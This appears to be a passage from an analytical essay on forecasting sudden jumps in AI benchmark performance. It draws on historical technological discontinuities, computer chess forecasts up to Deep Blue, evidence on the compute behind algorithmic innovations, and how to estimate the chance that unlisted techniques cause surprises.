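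Nuño Sempere used a less selected sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, including 12 with a big one. He guessed that a third of those 12, or 8% of all 50, would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust discontinuity. He also estimated that a technology that has a big discontinuity at some point has about a 1% chance of having it in any given year. These are one person's quick judgments, but his sample is much better suited to estimating a base rate.

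Neither estimate transfers easily to AI benchmarks, because a ten-year discontinuity is a very high bar in such a young field. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, did not meet it. It was only a few years ahead of the trend in its contest, and that trend covered only two years. Reasoning models would not count either if measured in compute, since a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of compute growth. They might count on a single benchmark. If scores rise by 4 points a year for five years and then go from 20% to 80% in the sixth, the discontinuity is 14 years.

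The count also depends on the curve the researchers extend and the kind of measure they use. They found eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of Royal Navy warships by assuming linear or exponential growth, but there are none if the trend is a hyperbola. Sixteen trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.3 for six trends in measures closer to a product's overall performance. A benchmark of one narrow skill is arguably more like a feature, which would fit the finding that combined capability indices are smoother than single benchmarks. The comparison between features and overall performance is weak, though, because many of the discontinuities came from ships and tall buildings.

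### Jumps that had visible precursors

At least two of the ten large, robust events had precursors that a forecaster could have tracked. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Ships had held the speed record for the crossing, and liners had gradually become faster over about eighty years. Planes were improving faster than ships, but they had no effect on the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first plane to cross non-stop travelled at about four times the speed of the fastest liners.

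A forecaster who tracked the range and speed of planes as well as Atlantic crossings could have estimated when the record for the fastest crossing would jump and by how much. The crossings alone would have shown a smooth trend in ship speeds. Tracking the planes is the best historical parallel for tracking a base model's success rate while its benchmark score is still near zero.

The minimum size of the jump in speed from the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was even more predictable. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, whereas the record-setting plane of 1945 flew at 288 knots. Anyone who expected such missiles to work could therefore have calculated the minimum from physics, but there is no equivalent calculation for benchmarks.

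Grace worked out both explanations afterwards. They show that the information existed, but not that anyone at the time would have picked the right trend from the many they could have followed.

### Computer chess

In chess, published forecasts came fairly close. Chess programs choose a move by examining possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Each move by one side is called a ply. With a standard technique for skipping irrelevant lines, looking one ply further ahead means examining about six times as many positions. By the 1970s, programmers had found that each extra ply added about 200 points to a program's rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points.

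Together these two facts convert speed into strength. A machine that becomes s times faster gains roughly

200 × ln s / ln 6

rating points, or 257 points for a tenfold increase in speed.

In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) used this relation to plan a successor to their machine Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second and had been performing at a rating of just over 2600. The new machine would examine a billion positions a second, 1,333 times as many, which the formula converts into a gain of about 800 points. They therefore expected a rating of about 3400, some 500 points above the record of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and thought the machine might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov replied that such a machine might defeat most grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

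IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, by 3.5 games to 2.5. The table compares this with earlier forecasts.

| Forecast | Basis | Predicted year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | Judgment | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| David Levy, 1986 | Trend in program ratings, 1967–1985 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 43 experts and strong players, 1989 | Judgment | Median about 2000, mean 2005 | 3 and 8 years late |
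| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Search speed and playing strength | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, 1993 | Judgment | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Simon's forecast comes from a talk that Open Philanthropy quotes. In the newsgroup thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, Whitley (1993) reports Levy's extrapolation and the 1989 survey. Hyatt, who wrote a leading chess program, gave his new estimate in the same thread.

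The median expert did as well as Levy's trend line, but had three more years of data. Individual answers were much less useful because they ranged from 1994 to never. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human. In the 1989 survey, Levy answered 2014, twenty years later than his own graph implied. Hyatt had answered 2000 but later pushed the date back because his program could not judge when an isolated pawn was worth defending. He was right that the problem was difficult, but a computer won the match anyway. The experts may have given too much weight to weaknesses they could see and too little to the rating trend.

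The formula relating speed to strength was less accurate than the dates suggest. According to Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Deep Blue averaged about 200 million positions a second. That is 267 times Deep Thought's speed, so the formula gives a rating of about 3220. A player with that rating should have scored about 5.2 out of 6 against Kasparov, but Deep Blue scored 3.5. Robinson (1995) extrapolated from other tests that, above a rating of 2500, each doubling of speed adds only about 40 points. This would put Deep Blue at about 2920 and its expected score at 3.2. Six games are too few to decide between the two ratings, and Deep Blue also evaluated positions better than Deep Thought. Still, the gain from speed had probably begun to shrink, and forecasters in 1990 would have struggled to measure this because no machine had played at that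 level.

Most of the error in the predicted date of 1992 came from the time it took to build the machine. Hsu's team began designing the new chip in earnest only in 1992 and had a first version in 1995. That version lost a match to Kasparov in 1996.

Three features of chess made these forecasts possible:

- **The method stayed the same.** Programmers refined it, but the strongest programs from the 1970s to Deep Blue all relied on deep search. This mattered because the relation between speed and strength changed with the program. Hans Berliner showed this by removing most of the chess knowledge from his program HiTech, according to a newsgroup thread started by Uski.
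- **The rating was continuous.** Deep Thought lost both games of an exhibition match against Kasparov in 1989. A benchmark that counted only wins against the champion would have given it zero, like every program before it. Its rating, based mostly on games against weaker players, showed that it was about 300 points behind.
- **Hardware improved at a roughly known rate.** The designers knew how many chips they planned to use and how fast each would be. Over the longer period from 1957 to 2019, computing power for chess grew by 38% a year, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). It found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more rating points, close to the 257 from the formula.

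*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites similar relations between compute and ratings in other games, including Go. It also notes that any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, because both programs and hardware have improved. Deep Blue's speed was therefore the threshold for programs of its time, and later programs needed far less speed.

Chess is a good precedent for predicting when a method that already works will reach a given level, but a weaker one for predicting jumps caused by new methods. AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. Search had also worked, at a low level, for decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so nobody had to predict when it would begin to work.

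### Whether ideas wait for compute

If compute determined when researchers could discover new methods, forecasters could also use compute growth to predict when discoveries would happen. Barnett (2025) collected the best evidence on this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper.

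Most of the papers needed little compute by today's standards. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost none, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 could have developed about half of the 36.

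Among the papers that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while compute for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. A typical discovery therefore used a shrinking share of the compute available to leading developers. This suggests that a lack of compute for experiments rarely delayed these discoveries, at least at the largest companies. Even with an exact forecast of compute growth, a forecaster could not have predicted from it when someone would think of the Transformer.

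Barnett's figures omit failed experiments and later tests at large scale, so developing an innovation took more compute than they show. But researchers often use whatever compute they have, and some could probably have made the same discovery with less. He also left out reinforcement learning and other methods used after pre-training, which produced the most important recent jump.

Hooker argues that compute is an unreliable guide even to what finished models can do. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes this to better data and training methods, and concludes that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Her examples compare parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute, but they add to the evidence that the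 compute needed for a given ability falls as training improves.

Her history of graphics chips illustrates a different problem for forecasters, which is that the growth rate of an input can jump when someone finds a better way to supply it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Such chips had existed for decades, but their makers had designed them for uses such as video games. Anyone who projected the cost of neural networks from ordinary processors would have expected such a drop to take much longer.

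People who emphasise scale accept that researchers have to find the ideas, but think good ideas often come too early to work. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, describes rereading old papers that had the right approach, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but "simply lacked the data & compute to actually make it stick". Researchers got better results at the time by adjusting an existing kind of network, so the better idea lost. He attributes the field's progress almost entirely to hardware and better use of it. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, similarly argues that computer chess took "a handful of good ideas" and, above all, a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

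Barnett's evidence is compatible with this view because it concerns when researchers discover a method, while Gwern describes when a known method becomes worth using. For example, a small experiment was enough to discover the Transformer, but its advantage over older networks grows with compute. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict when researchers will adopt an existing method, but they have much less basis for predicting when someone will propose a new one.

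### How much a few successes prove

Suppose someone lists six breakthroughs and finds that each arrived when the compute it needed became available. If the true share of breakthroughs that do so is p, the chance of finding six out of six is p⁶. This falls to 5% when

p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61.

The 95% lower bound on the true share is therefore 61%, so six perfect cases are consistent with a rule that fails more than a third of the time. If one of the six did not fit, the bound would fall to 42%. A bound of 90% would require 29 cases without an exception, and AI does not have that many well-documented breakthroughs.

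The calculation also assumes that the six are a random sample of breakthroughs, which they almost certainly are not. People remember the Transformer and AlexNet because they changed the field, and writers who believe in scale tend to choose cases that illustrate it. AI Impacts' sample had the same problem, but its researchers acknowledged it.

The claim that a breakthrough "arrived with its compute" can also be circular. If people infer how much compute a method needed from when it began to work, every method will appear to have arrived as soon as enough compute was available. A fair test requires an estimate of the compute needed that was written down before the method worked.

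Even a random sample of breakthroughs would leave out the techniques that got the compute and failed. Suppose 20 techniques received the compute their supporters asked for, and six of them worked. A historian who studied only the successes would find that all six had received that compute, but a forecaster who had predicted success for all 20 techniques would have been right 30% of the time.

The other 14 are hard to find because researchers seldom publish failures, and others have little reason to remember them. Moravec mentions in passing that chess programmers picked their good ideas by trial and error from a larger number of possibilities, but the history of computer chess is mostly about the ideas that worked. Gwern gives an example from AI. He had been interested in automated architecture search, which uses compute to find better network designs, but decided that the work had been a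 waste compared with enlarging a standard model.

Gwern's essay is also a useful partial record, because he listed what he expected from 2022 to 2024 and later added notes on what happened. Networks that replace the Transformer's attention layers with simpler ones remained worse, and developers did not adopt them. He had expected the largest image models to become robust against deliberately misleading images without special training, but researchers abandoned that work before anyone could confirm it. DeepMind's Gato, a single model for games, robotics and conversation, never got a larger successor, because Google moved the lab's effort to Gemini after ChatGPT's launch.

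Gato shows why a success rate is hard to calculate even with a good list of techniques. Nobody provided the compute to try it at large scale, so it neither succeeded nor failed there. A forecaster who counted it as a failure would underestimate how often techniques work, but one who left out all such cases might overestimate it, since developers tend to drop the projects that look least promising. Developers could provide better evidence by recording each technique they plan to scale up, the compute they expect it to need, and the result.

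### Techniques that nobody has listed

A forecast based on a list of techniques leaves out any that are not on the list. Some may be in a published paper that the forecaster missed. Others may be in use inside a company that has not disclosed them, and some do not exist yet.

Several of the largest discontinuities AI Impacts found came from science that was new at the time. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives for their weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, so a list of promising explosives from a few years earlier would have contained only chemical ones.

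A careful expert on superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, might have left the right answer off the list because physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. A related material superconducted above 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

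Gwern gives diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, as an example from AI. He writes that nobody expected them to become the leading method of image generation. He had not seen anyone explain, even afterwards, why people should have expected it. He therefore included "at least one" surprise of this kind by 2024 in his own forecast. It was sensible to allow for such a surprise, but a forecast about a particular benchmark needs to assign it a probability.

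Suppose the techniques on a forecaster's list give a 30% chance of a jump on some benchmark within two years, and unlisted techniques give an independent 20%. The chance of at least one jump is

1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.20) = 44%.

The two chances may not be independent, since more spending on research would raise both and a shortage of chips would lower both. The total could range from 30%, if an unlisted technique could succeed only when a listed one did too, to 50%, if the two never succeeded together. The 20% estimate matters more here than independence, and it is much harder to justify than the 30%.

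Sempere's estimate from general history is much lower, at 1% a year. That amounts to 2% over two years, which would raise the total only from 30% to 31%. But the estimate is for discontinuities far larger than a jump on one benchmark, so it is probably too low for this purpose.

Old lists of promising techniques would be a better source. A forecaster could take ten past two-year periods, find a list written at the start of each, and count the periods in which an unlisted technique caused a jump. If there were two, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%, and the total would be anywhere from 32% to 69%. The lists would have to be originals, because anyone who reconstructed them today would be tempted to include the techniques that later worked.

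A 20% chance over two years also implies that an unlisted technique causes a jump on the benchmark about once every nine years. Few AI benchmarks stay useful for that long, so the forecaster would have to combine evidence from many of them. But those benchmarks are not separate trials, because reasoning training raised scores on most benchmarks at about the same time. Fifty benchmarks that all jumped in 2024 would count as closer to one surprise than to fifty.
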